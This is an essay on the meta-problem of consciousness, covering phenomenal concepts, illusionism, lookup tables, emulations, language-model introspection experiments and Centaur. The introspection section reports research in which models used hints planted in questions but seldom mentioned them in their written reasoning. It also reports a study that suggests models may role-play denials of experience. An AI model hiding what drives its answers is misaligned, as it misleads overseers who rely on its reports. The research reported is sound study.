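These materialists concede that you couldn't work out from a description of the philosopher's neurons that she was experiencing red, although you could work out from a complete chemical description of a lake that it contained water. They attribute this difference to the special concepts we use when we think about our own experiences. Papineau, for example, says that to have such a concept, you must be able to focus on the experience while you have it and recreate it later in imagination. He compares these concepts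 to quotation marks, which let us refer to a word by displaying it. A description of neurons doesn't display the experience, so on this view it will always seem to leave something out.

On this account, the philosopher's sentence is partly right, because nothing she could learn about her neurons would let her work out how red looks. But she would be wrong to conclude that the look of red is something more than their activity.

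Chalmers objects that if we can explain concepts of this sort physically, they contain too little to explain her puzzlement. If her concept amounts to "this state", it doesn't include what the state is like, so it's not clear why she should find the state mysterious. We can also learn to recognise a kind of cactus without being able to describe it, and nobody thinks these cacti raise a deep problem about the physical world.

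### What her belief contains

Chalmers thinks that a topic-neutral explanation leaves out part of what the philosopher believes, as well as her experience. His main example in *The Conscious Mind* is an inverted twin, who is physically identical to the philosopher but experiences red things the way the philosopher experiences green ones. Both look at a tomato and say, "Nothing about my neurons tells you why red looks like this." A perfect model of one's speech is also a perfect model of the other's. But each uses the word "this" for a different quality, so Chalmers concludes that they have different beliefs.

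When the scientist leaves the black-and-white room and first sees a tomato, she learns that red things look like *this*. Her inverted twin would learn something else on leaving the same room, but both might report their discovery in the same words. Chalmers says that ordinary language can convey only something like "the sort of experience that red things usually cause in me", which fits different experiences in different people.

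He concludes from these cases that the experience is part of the belief, an idea he develops in a later paper, *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief*. If he is right, a topic-neutral explanation covers only the thinner judgment that a zombie could share, and not the philosopher's belief that neurons don't account for *this*.

The idea may also connect experience and belief more closely. Reducing Suffering's *What Knowledge of Consciousness Says about Theories of Consciousness* quotes Chalmers as saying there is "no causal distance between the experience and the belief". The philosopher wouldn't need a signal from her experience to form a belief about it, because the experience would already be part of the belief.

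This doesn't give the experience any more influence over what she says, because the twins say the same words despite any difference in their beliefs. Materialists who identify experience with brain activity will also reject the example, because they think physically identical twins must have the same experiences. They can still agree that thoughts about experience contain experiences, as Balog does. But in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Problem of Acquaintance*, Livingston argues that realists of both kinds have yet to explain how a person's acquaintance with an experience could justify what she says or believes about it.

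### Whether the speech has a topic-neutral explanation

Some realists doubt that a topic-neutral explanation can account even for the thinner judgment. Balog, a materialist, makes this argument in *Disillusioned*. She imagines someone who detests bright red carnations but likes all others. Offered a bright red one, this person says, "I don't want this carnation in my house." Her remark doesn't mention colour, but we can't explain it without mentioning colour, because she would have been happy with a pink one. Balog thinks that the judgment "I have first-hand knowledge of some X that is hard to explain physically" similarly doesn't mention experience, but that we can't explain why people make it without mentioning experience, or our sense of being directly acquainted with it.

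Balog supports this with an imagined group of yogis who can refer directly to certain states of their own brains while in them. The states have no feel, and the yogis admit that they don't know what sort of brain states these are. Their concepts seem to work almost exactly as ours do when we think about experience, if both are described topic-neutrally. But Balog thinks the yogis would probably not be puzzled by these states. An explanation based only on how the concepts work would wrongly predict that the yogis would be puzzled.

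If the yogis really do talk differently from the philosopher, and physics explains what people say, their brains must differ physically from hers. Accurate emulations would include that difference and output different sentences. Balog accepts that science could in principle explain the brain activity that goes with the philosopher's judgment, but she says this would explain neural events and not the judgment as we ordinarily describe it. Her reason is that what counts as an explanation depends on the concepts we use to describe what we are explaining.

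Her argument challenges anyone who wants to explain the speech in more general terms than a list of neural events without mentioning experience, though it doesn't show that the predictor is impossible. One such account is that a colour signal reaches the rest of the brain without a record of how the visual system computed it. This may also apply to the yogis, since they can't tell how their states arise either. Defenders of the account would have to find some further difference, perhaps in how the philosopher's brain compares colours with one another, or argue that the yogis would be puzzled after all. Nobody has met such a yogi, so it is hard to be confident about what they would say.

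### The illusionist's reply

Illusionists think realists are asking for an explanation of something that isn't there. Frankish (2019), in *The meta-problem is the problem of consciousness*, says that realists face a "hard meta-problem" of saying what could justify their continued confidence in experience once science has explained why they would be confident anyway. He expects any answer to involve a lot of metaphysics.

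Chalmers imagines how the argument would continue. The realist says that people obviously feel pain, so illusionism is false. The illusionist agrees that this seems obvious, but says that illusionism predicts it will seem so. The realist accepts this, but says that the evidence against illusionism is the pain itself, not the fact that people find it obvious. The illusionist denies that this is evidence.

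Chalmers sides with the realist, though he finds the illusionist's half of the conversation more interesting. He thinks neither side has yet answered the charge that its view is absurd. Illusionists would need to explain how a mind without experience could be like this, not just why people say it is. Realists would need to show that experience and the processes behind our reports are connected by their nature.

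Chalmers hopes that finding out why people make problem reports will help us understand the hard problem. White (2021), in *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier*, doubts this, because proponents of each main position can explain the reports in their own way and we can't tell which explanation is correct. The scan would narrow the options somewhat. If an emulation based on known physics kept mispredicting the philosopher's words, and the researchers could rule out errors in the scan, interactionists would have good evidence that something else was affecting her brain. Repeated success would count against some forms of interactionism, but correlationists, realizationists, identity theorists and illusionists would all have expected it.

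## Whether it matters how a model arrives at the same words

All of these tests depend only on whether the model's output matches what the philosopher says, so very different machines could pass them. One might look up her sentence in a table, another might imitate her published work, and a third might copy what her neurons do, step by step. Even if all three output "Nothing about my neurons tells you why red looks like this," they would not be equally useful for explaining why she says it. They might also differ in whether they experience anything.

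### A table of every conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued against the idea that a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. He imagined programmers listing every conversation that two parties could type in an hour and keeping those in which one party's replies make sense. They might choose the replies his Aunt Bertha would give. Each time someone types a line, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. It could reply sensibly for the whole hour, but Block thought it would have "the intelligence of a toaster".

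He added that his point would still hold if the programmers worked out Aunt Bertha's replies from a physiological theory of her. Researchers could do something similar with the scan by running an emulation of the philosopher through every possible conversation, recording its replies, and then deleting the emulation.

The table would be too large to build, but Block needed it to be possible only in principle. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000^1,000, or 10^4000, possible conversations of 1,000 words. Most of these are gibberish, but the table would need replies to much of it because someone might type it. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) limited what people could type and still estimated about 10^367 possible remarks at each turn. For an hour of roughly fifty exchanges, he estimated that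 the table would need about 10^17,500 entries. The observable universe has room for only about 10^185 objects one Planck length across, a length far smaller than any known particle.

Block compares his machine to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man looks like a genius until you learn his method. If the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers must have thought of that pun and put it on the list. Block rejects the objection that programmers deserve the credit for whatever any program does. He replies that if they gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, the intelligence it showed would be its own, just as ours is our own even though our parents helped produce it.

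His argument is about intelligence, and someone could accept it without concluding anything about experience. Yudkowsky applies the example to consciousness in *GAZP vs. GLUT*, whose title abbreviates his "generalized anti-zombie principle" and "giant lookup table". He argues that hardly any possible tables would produce sensible talk about an inner life, so we should ask how someone came to have one that does. If programmers filled it by simulating a person's brain, its talk came from that simulation. He compares the table to a mobile phone, which can produce a speech about consciousness because someone at the other end is giving one. If the programmers instead generated tables at random and something picked out one that talked like a human, the talk came from whatever did the picking. Yudkowsky thinks a table that talked this way by pure chance would not be conscious.

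This seems right as an account of why the table produces its words. Someone who opened the table and found the sentence about red stored under "conversation 4,071" would have to go back to the philosopher's brain, or its emulation, to learn why the sentence was there. But we could also trace the philosopher's remarks to her teachers, and theirs to earlier philosophers, so we need a reason to stop at her. Block's reply about puns gives one. She can work out an answer to an objection that none of her teachers thought of, whereas the table can only repeat an answer that someone or something else has already worked out.

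McDermott thinks people dismiss the table too quickly because they look at the simple program that consults it and ignore what the table contains. Programmers often speed up a program by calculating results in advance and storing them. Someone could start with a program that models a human mind and keep applying such changes automatically until only a table was left. McDermott argues that if we would credit the original program with certain mental states, we should credit the table with them too. He assumes only that a program could account for the parts of the mind other than experience, so he doesn't claim that the table would feel anything. *Behaviorism and psychologism* makes a different objection to Block, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, is the sign that it lacks intelligence.

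McDermott's gradual conversion does make it harder to draw a line between a table and an emulation. If the researchers replaced one emulated neuron with a small table of its responses, nobody would say they had destroyed the emulation. They could then do the same for two neurons, a whole colour area, and eventually the entire brain. However we describe the result's mental states, each replacement removes something the researchers could have studied. Once the table stores only finished replies, it has no colour circuit they could silence to see whether the remark about red goes away.

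### A model trained on her writing

A language model is a program that learns to predict the next piece of a text, and researchers can train it further on one person's work. In *Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) trained GPT-3 further on 15 of Dennett's books and 269 of his articles, with his help. They asked Dennett ten questions about subjects such as consciousness, free will and God, and collected four answers to each from the model. They discarded some of the model's answers, mostly for being too short, but did not select answers for quality.

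425 people tried to tell which of the five answers to each question was Dennett's. Random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. The 98 ordinary participants, most of whom had never heard of Dennett, did about that well. The 302 readers of a philosophy blog were right 48 per cent of the time, and the 25 experts on Dennett's work were right 51 per cent of the time. The researchers had expected the experts to reach at least 80 per cent.

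The model had learned to sound like Dennett, but it could not predict what he would say. When the researchers asked whether anyone could build a robot with beliefs, Dennett joked that the best way was still to have a baby. Only five experts picked this answer as his. Eleven picked one of the model's, possibly because it fitted better with what Dennett had written earlier in his career. The model also got him badly wrong at times. One of its two worst-rated answers described consciousness as "one of the great unmeasured forces in the universe", which Dennett would surely have hated.

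In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, then gave the transcripts to a model newer than GPT-3 and had it answer survey questions as each person would. Its answers matched the person's about 69 per cent of the time, while people who retook the survey two weeks later matched their own earlier answers about 81 per cent of the time. The model was therefore about 85 per cent as accurate as people were at reproducing their own answers, though choosing an option in a survey is much easier than producing a philosopher's exact words.

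A far better model, trained on everything our philosopher has ever said or written, might output her sentence about red word for word. It might have learned her favourite phrases and the subjects that get her talking. Or it might have learned something closer to her reasoning, because it could hardly predict her replies to new objections without tracking what she finds convincing. In the second case, it might partly meet Soares's standard of making the same claims for the same reasons. But it would have learned to talk about red from her descriptions, without ever seeing a tomato. Her word "this" refers to something she is looking at, and it isn't clear that the model's "this" would refer to anything.

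### Where a language model's statements about itself come from

This is much easier to investigate in language models than in people, because researchers can read the training text and change the model's internal activity. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) looks for the source of models' statements about their own minds. She argues that such a statement is evidence for what it reports only if it is about the model that produced it and depends on the state it describes.

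Šekrst followed two families of small models through their training, using 66 saved versions from the main stage and the later versions that turned one family into a chat assistant. Sentences in which an AI denies being conscious were almost absent from the text used in the main stage, but common in the much smaller set of example dialogues that developers chose for later training. This later training had only a shallow effect. When asked to write its own diary, the finished assistant described an ordinary human day. When Šekrst left out the hidden markers that show whose turn it is to speak, the models mostly behaved as they had before the later training.

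She concludes that a model's trained denials of consciousness are no better evidence than trained claims of it. Her models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, far fewer than commercial assistants have, so her results may not apply to those assistants.

People also learn to talk about experience from others. A child learns the word "headache" from her parents, but later she says it because her head hurts. So knowing where a speaker learned the words doesn't settle whether their use now depends on the state the words describe.

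In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) told seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to focus on their own focusing, and then asked what, if anything, the direct subjective experience was. Across 50 trials each, five of the models claimed an experience every time, and the other two did so in 96 and 66 per cent of trials. Six of the seven almost never made such claims if they had first written about Roman history or about consciousness in general, or if the researchers simply asked the question. The seventh, Claude 4 Opus, claimed an experience every time when simply asked.

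Berg and colleagues then studied an eighth model, Llama 3.3 70B, using a tool that finds patterns of internal activity associated with particular subjects. When they weakened patterns linked to deception and role-play, the model said it was conscious in 96 per cent of trials, compared with 16 per cent when they strengthened them. Weakening the patterns also made the model more accurate on a test of common misconceptions. The researchers suggest that models may be role-playing when they deny having experiences.

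This result is surprising, but the researchers had no independent way to tell whether the model was experiencing anything, so they couldn't check its answers. A model might become more truthful about geography, which its training text covers, and still lack accurate information about itself. Berg and colleagues also acknowledge that the model could be imitating human descriptions of experience without representing this as role-play, in which case weakening the role-play patterns wouldn't stop the imitation.

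### Putting a known state into the model

A better test is to create an internal state and see whether the model reports it. Lindsey (2026) did this with Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To get a pattern that roughly represented a word such as "dust", he recorded a model's internal activity just before it answered a request to talk about that word, then subtracted its average activity for other words. He then told the model that he might inject thoughts into its mind, added the pattern to its activity, and asked whether it detected an injected thought.

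At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and correctly identified it about 20 per cent of the time. It never reported one in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey counted a success only if the model reported the thought before using the word, because otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own writing about dust. Injecting the patterns also didn't make it say yes to unrelated questions. But Lindsey couldn't check the details the model added, such as that a thought felt like "a sudden awareness" or a light coming on, and suspected that it might have made them up.

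In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's side of a conversation, where it made no sense. When asked, the model said the word was an accident. If he also injected the pattern for bread into the model's activity before the word appeared, the model said it had meant the word and explained why. This is some evidence that its answer depended on its earlier internal activity, not just on whether the word fitted the conversation.

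Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the main experiment on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, using 821 concepts. Qwen detected an injection in up to 54 per cent of its coherent answers and Llama in up to 32 per cent, depending on where in the model the researchers injected the pattern. Neither named the right concept more than 14 per cent of the time. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" about three-quarters of the time, whatever the researchers had injected. They conclude that the models could tell that something unusual had happened but mostly guessed what it was.

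They also found that Qwen, at one of the settings where it did best, produced claims to feel as though it had hands in 29 per cent of trials. When they asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow, its answer was yes in 16 per cent of coherent trials. Reports of injected thoughts were more frequent than either of these, so a tendency to answer yes to odd questions doesn't explain the whole effect, though it may explain part of it.

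Even the ability to detect an injection may be less impressive than it sounds. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that in Lindsey's experiment the trials with an injection were also the only ones in which anything was unusual. They added trials in which they left the model's internal activity alone but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a certain subject. Two open models that had done well on the original test often reported these as injected thoughts too. When asked to choose between an injection, a manipulated prompt and neither, the models couldn't reliably tell the first two apart.

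Singh and colleagues argue that a model could pass the original test without representing its own states. A simple rule might make it output "my activations were altered" whenever its overall activity passed some threshold. They conclude that these experiments haven't shown that models can introspect, but leave open whether they can.

How the question is asked also matters. *Latent Introspection* (2026) describes a test in which researchers injected a concept while a model processed earlier text, stopped the injection, and then asked about it. A plain question got a yes for 0.3 per cent of real injections. When the prompt explained how a model might have access to its earlier states, this rose to 39.9 per cent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. So a model can carry information about its own past activity without its answers showing it until someone asks in the right way.

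Researchers have started to look for the parts responsible. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identifies some components that affect whether a model reports an injection and others that affect which position in the text it names. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews work of this kind and finds mixed evidence that models have privileged access to their own states. In one of the less favourable results it describes, models used hints that researchers had planted in questions but mentioned them in their written reasoning only a minority of the time.

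None of these experiments tests whether a model experiences anything, but Lederman and Mahowald note that their result resembles an influential 1977 account of people. In that account, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often make up explanations for their own behaviour. Similarly, the philosopher might be right that something about her response to red is unlike the other things she knows about, but be guessing when she says what it is. "Nothing about my neurons tells you why" would then be a guess, like "apple". The comparison fails only if she is a much better introspector than Qwen. She may well be, but the fluency of her report is not evidence either way.

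### A copy of her neurons

A neuron-by-neuron emulation is different because its states would correspond to hers. If she says "this" because a colour signal reaches the rest of her brain, a matching signal in the emulation would lead to the same word. Its reports about its own states would be roughly as accurate, and as confused, as hers. People who agree on all this still disagree about whether the emulation would experience red.

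Searle thought that running the right program wasn't enough to produce consciousness. A computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet, and he saw no reason to expect a simulated brain to be different. He thought brains produce consciousness through their particular biological powers, as stomachs digest food. On his view, the researchers would have a very good description of the process that gives the philosopher her experience, but they would not have reproduced it.

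Some simulations, unlike simulated rain, produce the real thing. When a computer simulates a pocket calculator adding 7 and 5, it does add them, and a simulated game of chess is a game of chess. The emulation's arguments about neurons would also be real arguments, which a colleague could find convincing. Searle's examples support his view only if experience is more like rain than like arithmetic, which is the point he and his opponents dispute.

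Chalmers tried to settle this in the 1990s with an argument about fading qualia. Suppose surgeons replace the philosopher's neurons one at a time with silicon chips. Each chip responds to its neighbours exactly as the old neuron did, so her behaviour never changes. If a silicon brain can't experience anything, then at some point her experience must have disappeared. It might have vanished when the surgeons replaced a particular neuron, but it would be very odd if one neuron made that much difference. Otherwise, it faded gradually. Halfway through, she might have only a faint pink experience when she looks at the tomato, while sincerely insisting that it is bright red.

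Chalmers finds this implausible because nothing else would be wrong with her. She could still reason, pay attention and notice small differences between shades, yet she would be mistaken about almost everything she was experiencing. He knew that some people who go blind insist they can see, but their reasoning is often impaired in other ways too. He concludes that the chips would most likely preserve her experience. He supports this with a version in which a switch moves her between a natural circuit and a silicon one. If the two gave her different experiences, the tomato could flicker between red and blue without her noticing.

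His claim is only about how experience works in our world, since he still thinks zombies are conceivable. Someone can resist it by saying that people can be that wrong about their own experience. Correlationists may find this easier to accept than most, because if a person's judgments would be the same whether her experience was vivid, faint or absent, it is less surprising that those judgments might fail to track it.

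The chips also differ from the emulation in how they run. Each chip physically sends signals to its neighbours, whereas an ordinary computer might use the same few processors to update every simulated neuron in turn. Chalmers thinks this doesn't matter as long as the parts of the running program affect one another in the same pattern as her neurons. Under integrated information theory it does matter, because only the computer's physical connections count.

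A stronger claim, made on LessWrong, is that a perfect predictor would undergo whatever it predicted. The argument is that to know exactly what a brain will do, a mind would have to carry out all of the brain's computations, since any shortcut would lead to errors. If those computations give the philosopher her experience of red, they would also give it to the predicting mind, which would then know about her experience by having it.

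This assumes there are no shortcuts, but there may be many for predicting her *speech*. The toe neurons from earlier don't affect her sentence, and if the researchers have the table, they don't need to compute anything else. Even if the predictor had to run her whole brain, it might not have her experience. A computer that emulates two people doesn't necessarily contain a third person who feels what both of them feel. The experience of red might belong only to the emulated philosopher, and the larger system might know no more about it than the researchers do.

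If the emulation does experience red, that still doesn't explain why the original philosopher does. The researchers would have a second philosopher who looks at a simulated tomato and says that nothing about her program explains why red looks like this. They could ask her more questions and run more experiments, if they thought this was ethical, but they would still need to explain why she and the original experience red.

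### When reports can't tell theories apart

Scientists who study consciousness usually rely on what people tell them. They show someone a faint red patch, ask whether she saw it, and compare her brain activity when she says yes with that when she says no. If different mechanisms can produce the same answers, it is unclear what these experiments can establish.

In 2019, Adrien Doerig and colleagues turned this into the unfolding argument. The emulation described earlier applies its rule, F, once for every millisecond and feeds each result back in. To cover ten seconds, engineers could instead build a row of ten thousand copies of F, each passing its result only to the next. For those ten seconds, the row would give the same outputs as the system with feedback, including the sentence about red.

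Integrated information theory holds that a system without feedback has no experience, so it implies that a suitable machine with feedback could be conscious while the row was not. But both would say that they saw the red patch, and press the same button at the same moment. Doerig and colleagues argue that if we trust reports, the row's report counts against the theory, and if we don't, the reports of human subjects can't support it. They think the same problem affects any theory that makes consciousness depend on how a system's parts are connected, regardless of what the system does.

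A defender can answer that we have better reasons to trust people than a row of circuits. Each of us knows our own case, and other people have brains like ours, so we can test a theory on people first and then apply it to machines. Scientists do something similar when they calibrate an instrument under familiar conditions and then use it somewhere they can't check. But two theories might agree about every human brain anyone has tested and disagree about the row, and asking the row wouldn't help us choose between them.

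Johannes Kleiner and Erik Hoel made the argument more general in 2021. They compare what a theory predicts about a subject's experience from her internal workings with what an experimenter infers from her reports. Suppose the theory predicts that the philosopher is seeing red, and she says so. The experimenter then replaces her with a system that works differently inside but gives the same reports. The experimenter still infers an experience of red, so if the theory now predicts a different experience, or none, the prediction and the inference conflict. If such substitutions are always possible, the theory is already false. But if its predictions depend only on the reports, they can never conflict with them, so no experiment of this sort could prove the theory wrong.

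One way out is to let what we infer from the words depend on how they were produced. We have a reason to discount the table's "I see red" that doesn't depend on any theory of consciousness, because we know someone stored that reply before the question was asked. Šekrst's requirement that a report depend on the state it describes would also exclude it. This approach helps less with the row of circuits, which computes its answer from the light and the question, just as the emulation does. Every intermediate state of the emulation also appears somewhere along the row.

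Hoel's *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) applies this reasoning to language models. A language model's internal connections stay fixed while people use it, so much simpler systems, including a lookup table, would give the same outputs. Hoel argues that any theory that counts those simpler systems as conscious is either trivial or impossible to test, and that language models are too similar to them to be treated differently. He thinks the argument doesn't apply to people because their brains keep changing as they learn. A substitute that matched the philosopher this morning would no longer match her after a conversation that changed her mind.

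One reply is that a table can allow for learning if it stores a response to every possible *history*, not just every possible question. Block's machine already chooses each reply based on everything said so far, and he thought the same method could in principle reproduce all of a person's behaviour. Such a table would include what the philosopher would say about red after reading any possible book. If so, learning makes the substitute table much larger but doesn't rule it out, and Hoel would need some further reason to treat the philosopher differently from a language model.

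## Whether accurate models of brains and behaviour have brought understanding

Nobody can yet emulate a philosopher, but researchers have built accurate models of a computer chip, people's choices in psychology experiments, and large parts of the brains of flies and mice. We can ask whether these models helped anyone understand the things they model.

### A microprocessor studied as if it were a brain

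In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried neuroscience's usual methods on a system that engineers already understand, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had photographed the chip through a microscope, worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, and written a simulation that reproduces the voltage on every wire. The simulation is accurate enough to run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds of each game, with nobody playing, and analysed the results as if they were recordings from an animal.

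They therefore began with a perfect emulation and the freedom to do any experiment on it, which is everything the philosopher's researchers could hope for. They also knew what a good explanation of the chip looks like. The processor reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out (by adding two stored numbers, for example), and goes on to the next. Engineering students learn this without having to follow each transistor.

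Jonas and Kording imitated studies of brain damage by disabling one transistor at a time and checking whether each game still drew its first frame. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two of the games, and 186 for only one. The transistors that only Donkey Kong needed aren't specialised for Donkey Kong. Each helps with some simple operation that the game happened to need while starting up and the others didn't. A neuroscientist who got this kind of result from an animal might wrongly conclude that some parts of its brain were specialised for a single behaviour.

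The other methods also found real patterns. Some transistors switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, much as some neurons respond to brightness, but Jonas and Kording knew that these transistors had no direct role in setting the pixel's brightness. Average activity in different areas of the chip had rhythms like those in brain recordings, but the rhythms were by-products of the computation. Another method infers that one area influences a second if the first area's past activity improves predictions of the second's. It correctly found that the chip's registers, which hold numbers, affect the accumulator, which holds results, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

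When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. These matches were correct, but nobody could have used them to work out how the chip follows instructions. Jonas and Kording concluded that current methods wouldn't be enough to understand a brain, even with unlimited data. They thought a better theory would have helped, because someone who knew that processors contain adders could have searched for one. They also wanted experiments that isolate a single operation, for instance by making the chip do the same sum at every step.

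Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too freely from processors to brains, but most of the differences they list should make the chip easier to understand. The chip does exactly the same thing every time, and it has one type of transistor, while the brain has hundreds of types of neurons.

The study is a warning about silencing parts of the philosopher's emulation to find out what her words depend on. Each lesion was an intervention of the kind Woodward asks for, and it correctly showed that Donkey Kong wouldn't start without that transistor. But starting a game involves many operations, and so does making a remark. Suppose silencing a few hundred neurons stops her saying "Nothing about my neurons tells you why red looks like this" and changes nothing else that the researchers test. Those neurons might be involved in how she thinks about red, or they might just help her begin sentences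 with "Nothing". The researchers would need to know whether she still makes the point in other words, whether she makes it about green, and whether she agrees when someone else makes it.

### Predicting what people choose

The best-known attempt to predict human behaviour across many situations is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They further trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on records of 160 psychology experiments, rewritten as text. In these experiments, 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices, for example between two slot machines with unknown payouts. They trained the model to predict only the choices, not the surrounding text.

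Binz and colleagues set aside a tenth of the participants for testing. They scored each model by the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the choice a person made, so lower scores are better. Centaur scored 0.44, against 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular kinds of experiment. Converted back into probabilities, these averages mean that Centaur gave people's choices a probability of about 64 per cent, and the psychologists' models gave them about 57 per cent. Centaur did better than the specialised models in all but one experiment.

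Centaur also did well on some experiments that weren't in its training data. One replaced an existing task's story about spaceships with one about magic carpets. Centaur scored 0.51 and a specialised model scored 0.61. Another gave people three options where similar training experiments had offered two. Centaur scored 0.42 and the specialised model 0.98, though the specialised model was at a disadvantage because its settings came from the two-option task. On logical reasoning questions, which Binz and colleagues had deliberately left out of the training data, Centaur scored 1.65 and Llama 1.92.

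Binz and colleagues call a model like Centaur a first step towards a unified theory of cognition, and say the next step should be to translate it into one. Their critics doubt that anyone can do this. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue that Centaur proposes no mechanisms of thought, so it can lead only to a unified model of behaviour without cognition. A serious theory of memory rules some things out, such as memories that become easier to recall over time. Orr and colleagues think the method used to train Centaur could fit a model to hypothetical people whose memories worked that way just as easily as to us.

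Bowers and colleagues make a similar complaint in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, and add that the model behaves in wildly implausible ways when an experiment is changed or the instructions are absurd. According to Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, it could recall up to 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, while people usually manage about seven. We would expect this from a system that can access the whole list as it answers, but it means that Centaur can't be used to explain why people forget the eighth digit.

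### Whether Centaur reads the question

A model could predict people's choices without using any information about the options. People often repeat or alternate their choices, so their past choices are a good guide to the next one. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that much of Centaur's advantage came from such patterns. Centaur beat the specialised models on some tasks even when it was given no information about the task.

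Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions in four experiments with an order to always answer J. A model that followed the order would have predicted the participants' choices very badly. Centaur predicted them less well than before, but still better than the specialised models in all four. When Liu and Ding removed everything except the list of past choices, Centaur outperformed the specialised models in two of the four. They concluded that Centaur doesn't really understand the instructions.

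A model can ignore the instructions and still use the content of the task, because a game's rules can often be worked out by watching people play. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) tested this by training fourteen smaller models on the same data and removing different kinds of information. Across 27 experiments, they hid what people had seen and the results people had got, but left people's choices in place. The models lost 75.7 per cent of what they had learned and did worse than chance. This suggests that models trained in this way use the content of the task, at least in experiments like those they trained on, though Oh and Gobet didn't run this test on Centaur itself.

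A model much smaller than Centaur can also match people's behaviour. With the right training settings, one of theirs with 0.6 billion parameters predicted new participants as well as their reproduction of Centaur, which has 70 billion. But on eighteen experiments from outside the training data, larger models were clearly better, and only three of the fourteen models beat the best one that hadn't been trained on people's choices. Oh and Gobet say models like these explain nothing about how a choice comes about. They think the models are useful for estimating a noise ceiling, the best score any theory could get given how unpredictable people are.

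A model can also predict people's next choices well without behaving like them. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) uses a task in which one slot machine pays out 80 per cent of the time and another 20 per cent, and the rates swap after 50 rounds. People notice after several rounds and switch machines. Because people rarely switch, a model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be right nearly every time. But if it plays by itself, it will keep choosing the machine that used to pay out more often. Centaur behaved like this in some runs. The original Llama was worse at predicting the next choice in this task, but switched machines more like people do.

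Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play by itself in a task where people decide how much to explore before settling on one option. Its average reward was 54.12, close to the human average of 52.78, and it explored about as much as people did. Namazova and colleagues tested it on the same kind of task and found that, unlike people, it didn't change its behaviour according to how many choices were left. Both results could be right, since a player can earn a normal reward while exploring at the wrong times.

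A model of the philosopher could have the same weakness. It could predict each new sentence well when given what she has actually said so far, but produce conversations she would never have when given only its own previous sentences. An emulation that met the strictest standard of perfection would pass both tests, while a model that passed only the first might have learned little more than that she tends to stay on the same subject.

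### Finding a rule with Centaur's help

Binz and colleagues give one example in which Centaur did help people explain something. Participants chose between two products after seeing which of four experts recommended each one, knowing that some experts were more reliable than others. Binz and colleagues asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, how the participants were deciding. It suggested, among other things, that they picked the product with more recommendations and followed the most reliable expert if there was a tie.

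They turned this suggestion into a model and compared it with Centaur using AIC, a score that rewards accuracy and penalises extra adjustable settings. The suggested rule scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5, where lower is better. They then looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted and the rule had missed. In all of these, the participant had chosen the product that had fewer recommendations but was recommended by a more reliable expert. So people seemed to weigh the number of recommendations against the experts' reliability, rather than considering reliability only to break ties. A model that combined the two in this way scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur, and is easy to understand.

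People found this rule after Centaur showed that the first rule was missing something predictable and where to look for it. This seems a more realistic benefit to expect from a predictor than a theory that emerges from it.

### Models of the fly's brain

Biologists have mapped the connections between nearly all the neurons in a fruit fly's brain. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used such a map, called a connectome, to simulate more than 125,000 neurons. Every simulated neuron follows the same simple rule, adding up its inputs and firing when they pass a threshold. The researchers activated the simulated neurons that detect sugar and looked at which others responded. The simulation predicted which neurons make a fly start feeding, and the researchers confirmed some of these predictions by using light to activate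 the same neurons in living flies.

This taught the researchers something about how the fly works, because they could follow the route from tasting sugar to extending the mouthparts and see how a bitter taste interferes with it. The simulation helped them find the route by letting them try out thousands of neurons before testing a few in real flies. But they already knew what they were looking for, since feeding begins with a taste and ends with a visible movement.

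*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) describes a model built from a map of the connections between 64 types of neurons that help flies see motion, without measurements of how strongly each neuron responds to its inputs. The researchers fixed the connections and trained the rest of the network to detect motion in videos. The model's neurons then behaved much like real ones, and the results agreed with 26 earlier studies. Much of this agreement concerned things biologists had already discovered, so it is better evidence that the method works than that it has brought new understanding. The agreement also suggests that knowing what a circuit is for can make up for many missing measurements.

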